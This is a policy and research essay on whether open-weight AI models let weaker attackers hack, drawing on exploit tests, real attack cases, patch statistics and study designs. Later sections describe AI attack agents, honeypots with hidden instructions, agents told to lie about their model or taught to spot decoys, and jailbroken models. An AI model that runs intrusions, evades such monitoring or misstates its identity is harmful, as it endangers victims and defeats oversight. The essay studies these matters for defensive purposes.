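Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Since the two models did about equally well in Anthropic's exploit tests, Glasswing's partners had a head start of a little over four and a half months on anyone relying on open models. AISI estimates that the usual lag is four to seven months.

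That could be plenty of time for a single flaw. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If a partner found a flaw on the first day and patched it two weeks later, users would have had about four months to install the fix. But the true average is probably longer, because Anthropic published the figure about six weeks after the project began, too early to count bugs that would take months to fix.

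The pace of fixes across all projects is less encouraging. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported, and by November 2 they had fixed 629, a little over three more each day. At that rate, they would fix about 400 flaws during a four-month lag and 700 during a seven-month lag. Clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even if no new reports arrived. Some of those reports are false alarms or trivial bugs, and the pace may improve, but an extra month or two of lag would not be enough to clear the backlog.

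A head start therefore helps a company a great deal if it fixes its own code and updates its users' software automatically. It helps a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports less, and it doesn't help the owner of a router that will never get an update.

### What defenders have changed

Google now updates Chrome every week, and Mozilla does the same with Firefox, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them from test versions to the main release more quickly. Keeping fixes private is harder for projects whose volunteers do all their work in public.

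Some maintainers have changed how they handle reports. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many. Its developers no longer have to keep minor flaws secret, but attackers can read the reports as soon as they arrive. Anthropic has started an optional scanning service for open-source projects. According to Cornelißen, the service has found more than 29,000 possible flaws and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. Maintainers get unchecked reports sooner but have to do more of the checking themselves.

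Money may help defenders more than additional findings. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, and *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes wider industry efforts. After the autumn's surge of disclosures revealed serious flaws in the programming language PHP, OpenSSF called for sustained investment in shared software in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), arguing that fixes were only a first step.

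For organisations that can't patch quickly, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any particular fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, turning off risky default settings and keeping detailed logs. These can stop an attacker who has a working exploit from getting much further, but someone has to set them up. Browsers update automatically, which protects even careless users, but most hospital equipment and old routers don't.

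## What recorded attacks show so far

Researchers depend on records of real attacks to learn what attackers have done with open models, since benchmarks and trials show only what they could do. These records seldom identify the model involved.

### Attacks that involved an open model

NTIA's one real example, involving Llama 2, matches a case that the security company CrowdStrike described in early 2024. Members of Scattered Spider, a group that had already broken into several large companies, ran a script inside a financial firm's network to download details of its users' accounts. CrowdStrike suspected that Llama 2 had written the script because it alternated comments and commands, as that model's output does. The group was skilled, and an ordinary administrator could have written the script, so the model saved a little time at most.

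In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that calls an open model while it runs. The team linked the malware, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. The attackers had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies. On a victim's computer, the program prompted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder for commands to list the machine's details and copy its documents, then ran whatever came back. Google (2025) described this "just-in-time" use of AI in malware as a first. APT28 hardly needed the model, since a few fixed lines of code could have stolen the same files, though commands that change each time may be harder for antivirus software to recognise. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so the attackers didn't have the privacy of running a downloaded copy.

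Other malware of this kind relies on a closed model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini, which returns the next place to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected to the program. That would have been much harder if the program had called an open model on the attackers' own server.

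The weakest attacker in these cases was a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills. Amazon reported in February 2026 that the attacker had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Outside researchers who examined the attacker's exposed server found that the attacker had used DeepSeek's model to plan attacks and Claude to help carry them out. The attacker got in through weak passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, without using any software flaws, and gave up on well-defended targets. Password-guessing scripts are decades old and could also have got in, but Amazon thought this many break-ins would once have required a larger and more skilled team. DeepSeek's weights were public, but Amazon described the models as commercial services, so a closed model of the same ability would have served the attacker equally well.

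Ezra and Zhang describe a campaign in which one operator directed a few hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model. This campaign also suggests that models mainly increase the scale of attacks.

### An automated attack on French websites

In November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a more ambitious system, which it named exploit_agent. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system continuously compares the code of widely used software before and after each update. When a security fix appears, the system identifies the flaw it removed, writes an exploit and launches it. Some of the system's models were frontier models, and others ran on machines the attackers controlled, so these almost certainly had open weights.

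Stolen data on one of the attackers' servers appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. The investigators also found scripts for guessing passwords and for planting webshells, small programs that let an attacker send commands to a hijacked web server. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. The extent of the damage is unclear.

Mirai and other older malware also spread without supervision, but with a fixed set of methods. exploit_agent can write a new exploit for each new fix, as Epoch AI had shown GLM-5.3 could do against Firefox, so it is the strongest case so far of attackers using open models for something older tools couldn't do. But how much the local models contributed is unknown. They might have written the exploits, or only sorted through updates so that the attackers could save money on frontier models.

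Google said that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. Someone still had to build the system and enter the access keys, and whoever did was not a beginner. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company placed the overall threat at a stage that involves at least one human operator. Mancini also quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, who said that such attacks exploit unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale, rather than relying on "groundbreaking methods". *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026) promotes an AI defence product alongside the finding, so Google has a commercial interest in it.

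Google also saw attackers use ready-made agent software, including CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. This software is open source, but the attackers may have used it with a closed model, since such programs can generally connect to either kind.

The September headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) goes further than these cases support. Scattered Spider and APT28 were already capable, the FortiGate attacker stuck to easy targets, and exploit_agent went after unpatched websites. None of these cases shows a weak attacker using an open model to do what only a well-resourced group could do before, as a break with the trend would require.

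### Attack figures before and after the summer's releases

GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026, Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. The table compares Google's counts, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google* and by Otto, with ransomware figures from the security company Rapid7, reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

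| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed per month | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities, monthly average | 10.6 in 2025 | 17.6 in January–August 2026 |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 in 2025, 11 earlier in 2026 | 22 in August 2026 |
| Ransomware incidents at government bodies in the ten countries reporting most | 48 in April–June 2026 | 55 in July–September 2026 |

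The monthly average of exploited vulnerabilities rose by about two-thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google figure of almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison. Either way, most of the January to August period came before any of the three releases.

August's jump in zero-days is harder to dismiss. If zero-days arrived independently at 11 a month, fewer than 1% of months would have 22 or more. But they often come in groups, because one attack may need several, so such a month is more likely than that figure suggests. The yearly totals were also already uneven, with 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). Private copies of GLM-5.3 are unlikely to explain the jump, since its weights came out only at the end of the month, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could have contributed.

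The number of exploited vulnerabilities also depends on who counts them. For 2025, Google counted 127. Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2025* gives 256, and VulnCheck's total, as reproduced by longform.social, is 884. A company with more sensors, or a looser definition of exploitation, will find more. Comparing one company's count from before a model's release with another's from after it could therefore show a large change even if the amount of exploitation had stayed the same. Google also warns that its own figures may change as past incidents come to light.

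The time between disclosure and exploitation was already shrinking before the summer. Charrier and Weiner found an average of five days for 2023, and Rapid7 found an average of three days for July–September 2026, with 71% of the exploitation it tracked starting within a week. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploited about a quarter of the vulnerabilities in its 2024 data on or before the day of disclosure, and nearly a third in 2025. Hive Pro cites a project whose median fell from just under seven days in 2023 to four hours in 2024, then below zero in 2025, meaning attackers exploited most of the flaws it tracked before disclosure. These figures differ, partly because averages and medians treat early attacks differently, but all show exploitation getting faster before open models were very good at hacking.

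The ransomware figures are weak evidence so far, because a difference of seven incidents between two quarters could easily be chance. Rapid7 also counted 1,112 American victims on leak sites, where gangs threaten to publish stolen data. Victims who pay quickly may never appear there, and gangs sometimes exaggerate or list the same victim twice.

Figures for financial losses arrive even later. The FBI publishes its total for reported internet crime each spring, so its figures for autumn 2026 won't come out until 2027. That total rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, well before the strong open releases, and much of it was fraud that involved no hacking. The trend also depends on which losses are counted, since the analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell by about a third over the same period.

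Google and Rapid7 also describe AI's role differently. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described attackers using AI in their operations. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said that people mistake an explosion in vulnerability discovery for an explosion in exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". But Google's counts show exploitation rising, though from a low base. The share of attacks that used AI could also be far higher than 8%, because that figure only counts reports that mention it.

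### Black October

According to Kedrosky (2026) in *The Hackening Has Begun*, roughly half of all critical vulnerabilities on record as of October 24, 2026 were reported that year, and 5.2% were reported that month. AI seems to find flaws that are especially useful to attackers. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the flaws found with AI allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine over a network.

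The most alarming disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, played a key role in identifying the problem. One of the flaws had already come up in a 2024 security audit, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's developers couldn't agree on a fix, partly because nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Then a review by AI companies in August 2026 made it look much more serious.

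Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found PHP2Shell before attackers did. Between The Hacks' *Black October* reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded attempts to use the flaws starting on October 17, four days before their disclosure. Those attackers may have found the flaws themselves, with or without a model, or learned of them from someone who knew about the coming fix.

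Open models probably found some of the other flaws disclosed in October. In August, Z.ai was still keeping most of GLM-5.3's 2,436 findings secret. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says they included flaws in operating systems and browser engines, some about 40 years old. It is unclear how many of them were disclosed that month.

One attacker later combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 24 firewalls and a management server, three of them associated with a US government-affiliated network. On October 27 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. But the software company Broadcom had no information that anyone was exploiting a group of VMware flaws when it disclosed them, though two had severity scores as high as 9.8 out of 10.

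Within days of the PHP fix, attackers also published hundreds of supposed exploits online. Most failed to run, and Google thought AI had probably written them.

The most visible disruption came from defenders, as companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 while they installed the fix. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. The shutdowns still cost money and kept people from using sites they needed, and a count of successful attacks would miss that harm.

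Late in the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance disclosed unauthorised withdrawals, and news reports put the suspected theft in the billions of dollars. Lambert considers cryptocurrency theft a poor indicator of new harm, because thieves were stealing huge sums from exchanges long before these models existed.

The autumn's attacks broadly fit Lambert's forecast of an acceleration rather than a step change. Attackers exploited fixes quickly and broke into real networks, but they mostly attacked unpatched or exposed systems, and familiar defences such as updating software still worked. Lambert's threshold for a step change was public infrastructure going down. Some government websites went down in October, but only because their operators switched them off. Lambert also treats reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system is working, but those reports could equally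 mean that responders would struggle with a second month like October.

October is a weaker test of Lambert's prediction about open models because a closed model was behind the PHP2Shell alarm. The disclosure, the shutdowns and the rush to patch could have happened even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3. The month shows how the world coped with a sudden supply of serious flaws, whatever their source.

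### Why private use seldom comes to light

Companies that run closed models can study misuse in their own logs. Anthropic, for example, gives malicious users a risk score based on who they appear to be, how much Claude contributed and how much harm resulted. Nobody can do this for an open model running on an attacker's own machine. Closed models would therefore appear in more published cases even if attackers used open ones just as often.

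Investigators usually have only what reached the victim's network, such as files, commands and login records. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, which they planned to use in a mass attack. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool if the attacker already had a valid password. Google recognised the code as a model's work from its textbook style, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Google didn't think Gemini was involved, but it didn't name the model that was.

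Code style may become a less reliable clue to which model wrote the code as developers train models on one another's outputs. When GLM-5.2 came out, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it might have been distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios. If so, code from the open model could look much like code from the closed ones. Criminals' descriptions of their tools can also mislead. Sellers of a criminal service called Xanthorox presented it as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones.

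Several of the best-documented cases came to light because of what attackers left on their own servers. This was true of the hacker in Addis Ababa, the FortiGate attacker and the group behind exploit_agent. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in the public record and are also the most likely to take the trouble to run a model privately.

Publication can also take a long time. Rapid7's report for July–September 2026 describes a North Korea-linked toolkit that attackers had probably been using since early 2025. If it takes a year and a half to describe an attack on a large company, the lack of reported attacks in the three months after GLM-5.3's release is only weak evidence that attackers haven't used it. Attackers also need time to learn a new model, and may wait inside a network for weeks before they steal or lock anything.

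Suppose attackers used privately run open models in 20 serious attacks this autumn. If investigators have a 10% chance of identifying the model and a 25% chance of then publishing their findings by December, each attack has a 2.5% chance of becoming a public case by then. The chance that none of the 20 becomes public is about 60%. With 200 such attacks, it would be below 1%. A lack of public cases can therefore be evidence against a huge wave of attacks, but not against a moderate one.

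Criminal forums give an earlier signal. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking. Interest had clearly grown since December 2025, when the posts that Hughes and colleagues read ended. But Baker added that many of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks "just aren't that good", and that attackers weren't yet skilled enough at using models to do what they wanted.

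### Other explanations for a rise in attacks

A rise in attacks after an open release wouldn't show that the release caused it, because closed models improved during the same months and attackers were still working to get access to them. Google's May report describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models, with software that opens accounts automatically and replaces any that the provider bans. Attackers who were satisfied with free open models would have had little reason to pay for this.

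Attackers also had many more flaws to choose from. Hive Pro counts about 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, so the 127 that Google saw attackers exploit were about 0.26% of the total. Greig reports that CISA had counted more than 67,000 for 2026 by late September, and Google's 141 exploited flaws are about 0.21% of those. The periods and methods don't match exactly, but the share doesn't seem to have risen. Exploitation could have grown largely because more flaws were published, with attackers using about the same small fraction of them.

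Defenders' use of AI adds to that supply. Early in 2026, a research agent from the company Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which helps companies manage remote access. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure in February, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within a week five more were doing the same. Some stole data, while others installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The attackers may have used models to study the fix, but human experts have turned fixes into exploits for decades. Google thought that faster exploitation of known flaws like this one, rather than a surge in new zero-days, explained most of the year's growth up to August.

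Finding an open model on an attacker's server doesn't show what the attacker would have done without it. The operators of exploit_agent already had access to frontier models. Without a suitable open model, they might have run the whole system on frontier models, at greater cost and with a greater chance of losing their accounts, or they might have decided it wasn't worth building.

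## What evidence would settle the question

To find out what attackers would have done without open models, researchers have to compare people who have access to one with similar people who don't, or compare events after a release with a good estimate of what would have happened without it.

### What each outcome predicts

If the old trend continues, attacks will keep growing at the same pace and come from the same mix of attackers. If it accelerates, familiar kinds of attack will increase faster. If it breaks, unskilled people will repeatedly carry out attacks that used to need experts, or cause losses on a new scale.

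A change in the growth rate of attacks takes time to detect. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month, growing by 2% a month, and a release raises the growth to 4%. Three months later there would be 1,125 attacks a month instead of 1,061, a 6% difference that ordinary variation could easily hide. After a year there would be 1,601 instead of 1,268. On these invented numbers, nobody could expect to see the effect of GLM-5.3 in attack counts before well into 2027. A release might also cause a single jump in attacks, after which growth returns to its old rate, and this would add to the harm but would not be an acceleration.

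Record losses are easy to misread because they occur even when nothing has changed. If the size of each year's worst loss varies at random around a steady level, each year has a one-in-ten chance of having the worst loss in ten years. Two such years in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. It also matters who caused the loss, because a record theft by a state agency is little evidence of what weak attackers can do.

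### A trial with four groups

The most direct test would be a randomised trial. Researchers would assign beginners at random to four groups, and everyone would attack the same test networks with one of these:

- a search engine and existing hacking tools such as Metasploit
- a closed model with its safeguards on
- an open model as its developer released it
- the same open model with its safeguards removed

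Comparing the closed-model group with the tools-only group would show how much AI already helps. Comparing the closed-model group with the group using the open model stripped of its refusals would show what an open release adds for a beginner who could otherwise open an account with a closed service. Comparing the two open-model groups would show how much protection the refusals trained into the weights provide. Since everyone takes part in the same weeks, progress in closed models can't distort the result.

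Past trials tested only parts of this question. Meta compared how people performed with a search engine alone and with a search engine plus its open model, Llama 3. RAND compared performance with closed models to performance without AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI agent and compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national hacking challenge, so the novice's own talent could explain part of the difference.

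Researchers would need about 640 people for the trial, or 160 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 30% to 45%. That is roughly four times as many people as RAND recruited. They would need about 1,400 in total to detect a rise from 30% to 40% with the same probability.

Even a large trial could mislead. If the open model is weaker than the closed one, the open group may do worse even though the lack of safeguards helps it. A fifth group could use the same open model through a service with filters and monitoring, which would separate the effect of openness from that of the model's capability. Giving each group only one model is also unrealistic, because criminals who download an open model don't give up their accounts with closed ones. Each group should therefore keep the tools of the groups before it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use,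 In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a biology trial, let novices use several models because a single-model design misses how people check one model's answers against another's.

A study that gives participants a working model with its safeguards already removed overstates what a beginner could do alone, because a beginner would also have to find the model, pay for computing power and set it up. A one-day session misses the effect of account bans, because it ends before a closed model's developer would normally ban the user.

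Developers can run a cheaper comparison before a release, without human participants, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The baseline models need the same treatment as the new one. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but tested the rival open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as released. That tends to exaggerate what the new model adds, so their finding that gpt-oss added little is more convincing. A developer that wanted a reassuring answer could train only the rival models to be dangerous, which would tend to understate what its own model adds.

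### Release dates and the progress of closed models

Researchers can also use the trend in attacks before an open-weight model's release to project how many will follow, then compare the projection with the actual number. This method uses real attacks instead of volunteers, and it can detect a sudden change.

The main obstacle to measuring the effect of an open release on attacks is that closed models improve at the same time. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by more than half in three months. If attacks rise in the three months after an open release, better closed models could fully explain the increase.

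Developers sometimes offer a model through their own service before they publish the weights, and this interval could help separate the effect of openness from the effect of the model's skill. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI. If attacks rose after the weights came out but not after the launch, openness would be a better explanation than skill. UK AISI and CAISI also found in tests that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, so the weights mostly gave attackers privacy, the freedom to modify the model, and the certainty of keeping it.

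Eleven days is too short, though, because criminals need longer to adopt a tool. A gap of several months would be more informative, and pooling many releases would reduce the chance that one unrelated event, such as the PHP disclosure in October, explains the result. Developers could randomly choose how long each model stays closed, which would come close to a randomised trial of open release. But attackers who know that the weights are coming may wait for them, and a developer whose rivals publish sooner would have a strong reason to drop out.

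### Comparing what open and closed models can break

Comparing targets could also help separate the effect of open releases from that of better closed models. At any moment, some systems can be broken by both open and closed models, some only by closed models, and some by neither. Kimi K3, for example, could not gain full control through any of the browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so through about half of them. Better closed models should increase attacks on everything they can break. An open release should cause an extra increase only among the targets that the open model can break.

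The numbers below are invented. They show attacks per month in the half-year before an open release and the half-year after it.

| Targets | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither open nor closed models can break them | 100 | 110 | × 1.1 |
| Only closed models can break them | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Both open and closed models can break them | 200 | 360 | × 1.8 |

An estimated 60 of the 160 extra attacks a month in the last group are due to the model's open release, though a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 160 to it. Attacks grew by 10% even where models were no help, so about 20 of the 160 would have happened without AI. Where only closed models could help, attacks grew by 50%. At that rate, the last group would have gone from 200 attacks a month to 300 without the open release, so AI in general accounts for another 80.

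This estimate assumes that closed models would have increased attacks on both kinds of breakable target by the same proportion. Researchers can check whether attacks on the two kinds rose together before the release, but can't be sure that this would have continued without the release. Targets that an open model can break are usually easier, and may attract different criminals.

Attackers can also move between targets. Suppose 15 of the attacks in the last group would otherwise have hit targets that only closed models can break. Without the release, that middle group would have had 165 attacks, a growth of 65%, and the last group, growing at the same rate, would have had 330. The release then brought the easier targets 30 extra attacks a month, not 60, and 15 of those moved from the middle group, so only 15 are new. The same table therefore fits an effect of either 60 or 15 attacks a month,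 and researchers would need to follow individual attackers to tell which is right.

Sorting the targets is also difficult, because which targets a model can reach depends on who is using it. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) describes an experiment by Niels Provos, a former Google engineer. Provos wrote software to coordinate older commercial and open-weight models, which then found the same bugs that Mythos had found. An expert with an old open model could evidently reach targets that a beginner with the same model could not. A study of weak attackers should therefore sort targets by what a model achieves with little guidance.

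A study could start by comparing attacks on Firefox and Chrome, since Epoch AI's researchers broke Firefox with GLM-5.3 but failed with Chrome. Because Chrome has far more users, the study would have to compare attacks on each browser with earlier attacks on the same browser. The results would also soon be out of date, because both browsers' developers keep fixing flaws and a newer open model may succeed against Chrome.

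### Decoys that identify the attacking model

Researchers can use decoy systems, known as honeypots, to find out which model is attacking without waiting for an attacker to leave files behind. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran fake vulnerable servers at ten internet addresses for about three months. They hid instructions in the text that visitors saw. An ordinary attack script would ignore these, while a person would need several seconds to read and answer them. The AI agents they tested beforehand answered in about 1.7 seconds. Out of 8,130,731 attack attempts, they found eight possible AI agents, at least one of which answered so slowly that it was probably a person.

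By 2026 newer models recognised such hidden instructions as a trick. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that ask for identifying details as part of an ordinary-looking procedure. One is a server that appears to hold login keys for electricity substations. To get the keys, an agent has to name its model and write several maintenance records. If the name is missing or implausible, the researchers compare the writing with samples from known models. On two such decoys they identified the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time. Using writing style alone, they were right only about half the time.

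An attacker can tell an agent to lie about which model it runs on. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, their accuracy in identifying the models fell from 95% to 8%. It recovered to 79% when they accepted a name only if they had writing samples for that model, and otherwise relied on writing style. A small trial on the open internet has already recorded real attacks, including one by an agent running DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the 15 models.

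A large network of these decoys could show what share of AI attacks use open models, and whether that share jumps when new weights come out. This would work even if attackers ran the models privately. But classification errors would distort the share. If 20% of AI attacks used open models, and the decoys misclassified 10% of open-model attacks and 10% of closed-model attacks, the measured share would be 26%. Pasquini and colleagues also had few closed models to compare, because the most capable ones refused to carry out the attacks.

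Careful attackers may avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent given a list of warning signs recognised common decoys 97% of the time, compared with 19% without the list. Researchers also can't tell from a decoy whether the person behind the agent is a beginner, or would have used a closed model if no open one had existed.

### Shared records of real attacks

Only investigations of real attacks connect a model to actual damage. Casper and colleagues list tracing open models among the unsolved technical problems in managing the models' risks, since many people modify and redistribute the weights. Better tracing would help most if incident responders, insurers and police recorded their findings in the same format. A useful record would give the model, the evidence for identifying it, where it ran, how the attacker got in, the victim's losses, and whether the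 attacker also had accounts with closed services. Those accounts are the best available clue to what the attacker would have done without the open model. Investigators would also need to record the cases in which they couldn't identify a model, because otherwise nobody could work out what share of attacks involved one.

Australia's new Cyber Incident Review Board may be suited to collecting such evidence. Uren reports that it will study major incidents without assigning blame, and that the law lists novel methods or technologies among the reasons to review a case. He thinks the ban on blame weakens the board, because it can't say that a victim neglected security. But the ban may help the board collect facts about attackers, since victims have less to fear from cooperating.

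Shared records can also help estimate how many attacks went undetected. Suppose police identify 20 attacks that used privately run open models, security companies identify 30, and six attacks appear on both lists. If the two groups find cases independently, the true total is about 20 × 30 ÷ 6, or 100. The real number is probably higher, because some attackers may be careful enough to escape both groups.

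### NTIA's advice to monitor before restricting

In 2024 NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. Its *Recommendations* advised the US government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. Each risk would have its own indicators, thresholds and possible responses. NTIA wanted some indicators to give early warning, because nobody can withdraw a capability once it is in an open model. One such indicator was the "policymaking runway", or capability lag, which is the time between closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it.

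An appendix to the NTIA report shows how this might work for a weapon, using two indicators: how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a master's degree could make it with materials that any specialist supplier sells freely, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA gave no similar grid for cyberattacks, but one could combine the skill an attacker needs, which AISI's task grades already approximate, with the cost of computing power and servers.

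NTIA warned in its *Background* chapter that, under its own approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models had been released. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

Since then, governments have measured fairly well how far open models lag behind closed ones. CAISI tested the hacking skills of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and has kept testing its successors. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap in general ability at four to eight months, and AISI later measured the gap in hacking separately. There is much less evidence on the other parts of the plan. None of these assessments includes a score at which a government would act. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison made on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying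 the model. They propose deciding in advance which changes would trigger a new test.

In May 2026 Uren made a similar case for watching first. He wanted to know how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, whether the number is rising, whether software makers fix them, and how well older and open models do the same work. Most of these questions are easier to answer now than they were in May. But they are about flaws and fixes, and a government could answer them all fully without knowing whether beginners were attacking more people.

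### Results that should change minds

A result should change someone's mind only to the extent that people with rival views gave it different probabilities. Suppose someone who expects a break gives a 50% chance of a clear case within a year of GLM-5.3's release, and someone who expects an acceleration gives 5%. If no case appears that year, the odds in favour of a break should fall by about half, and if one does, they should rise tenfold. Three months without a case should hardly change either person's mind, and neither should a new benchmark record, which all sides expect.

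People who think the old trend is simply continuing should change their view if attacks on targets within reach of open models increase more than attacks on other targets after several separate releases. They should also change it if beginners using an open model with its safeguards removed do much better in a trial than beginners using a safeguarded closed model. If the two groups do about equally well, the case against open weights in particular becomes much weaker, even if both do far better than people without AI.

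Those who expect an acceleration should be ready to revise their view in either direction. If attacks kept growing at the same rate for a year or more, and decoys showed that attackers were using open models, that would favour a continuation of the older trend. Several well-documented cases of unskilled people getting through actively defended networks and collecting the money would favour a break from it, though a single case might be luck.

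The strongest evidence against the view that open-weight models change who can attack would be beginners failing even with capable agents. If trial participants can break into a network but get caught by its defenders, and if arrest records still show that experienced criminals carry out the serious attacks, then a lack of hacking skill was not the only thing holding beginners back. By the end of 2027, GLM-5.3 will have been freely available for about 16 months, so it will be harder to argue that attackers haven't had enough time.

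### What data can't settle

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do. Suppose everyone accepts that an open release has a 25% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, an expected loss of $5 billion, and that keeping the model closed would prevent it. Someone who values open access at $2 billion would keep the model closed, while someone who values it at $10 billion would release it. Only part of that value is economic and in principle measurable. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, compares people who own their AI with free farmers, and people who depend on a company's permission with serfs. Counting attacks can't measure how much that independence is worth. Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that research would ever resolve some of the philosophical tensions in this debate.

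People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. NTIA thought the government should consider intervening only when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, which Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* calls a relatively high standard. That standard puts the burden on those who want restrictions. Someone more concerned that a release is permanent might instead ask developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it. While the evidence is thin, whichever side bears the burden will usually lose, so this choice can decide the policy before any study is finished. It also affects how people interpret the studies. Novices in RAND's trial made a statistically insignificant gain, which a reader who wants proof of harm will count as no effect and a reader who wants proof of safety will count as a warning.

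People also disagree about whether to wait for the first serious harm before banning open models. Astral Codex Ten expects hacking with these models to cause perhaps billions of dollars of damage, after which governments would quickly ban them. The post argues that campaigning for a ban before then would fail and waste political influence, and that supporters of open models deserve a chance to prove the pessimists wrong. It concedes that accepting this damage sounds callous. However, a later ban would not remove the copies attackers already have, and people who did not choose to wait would bear the losses in the meantime.
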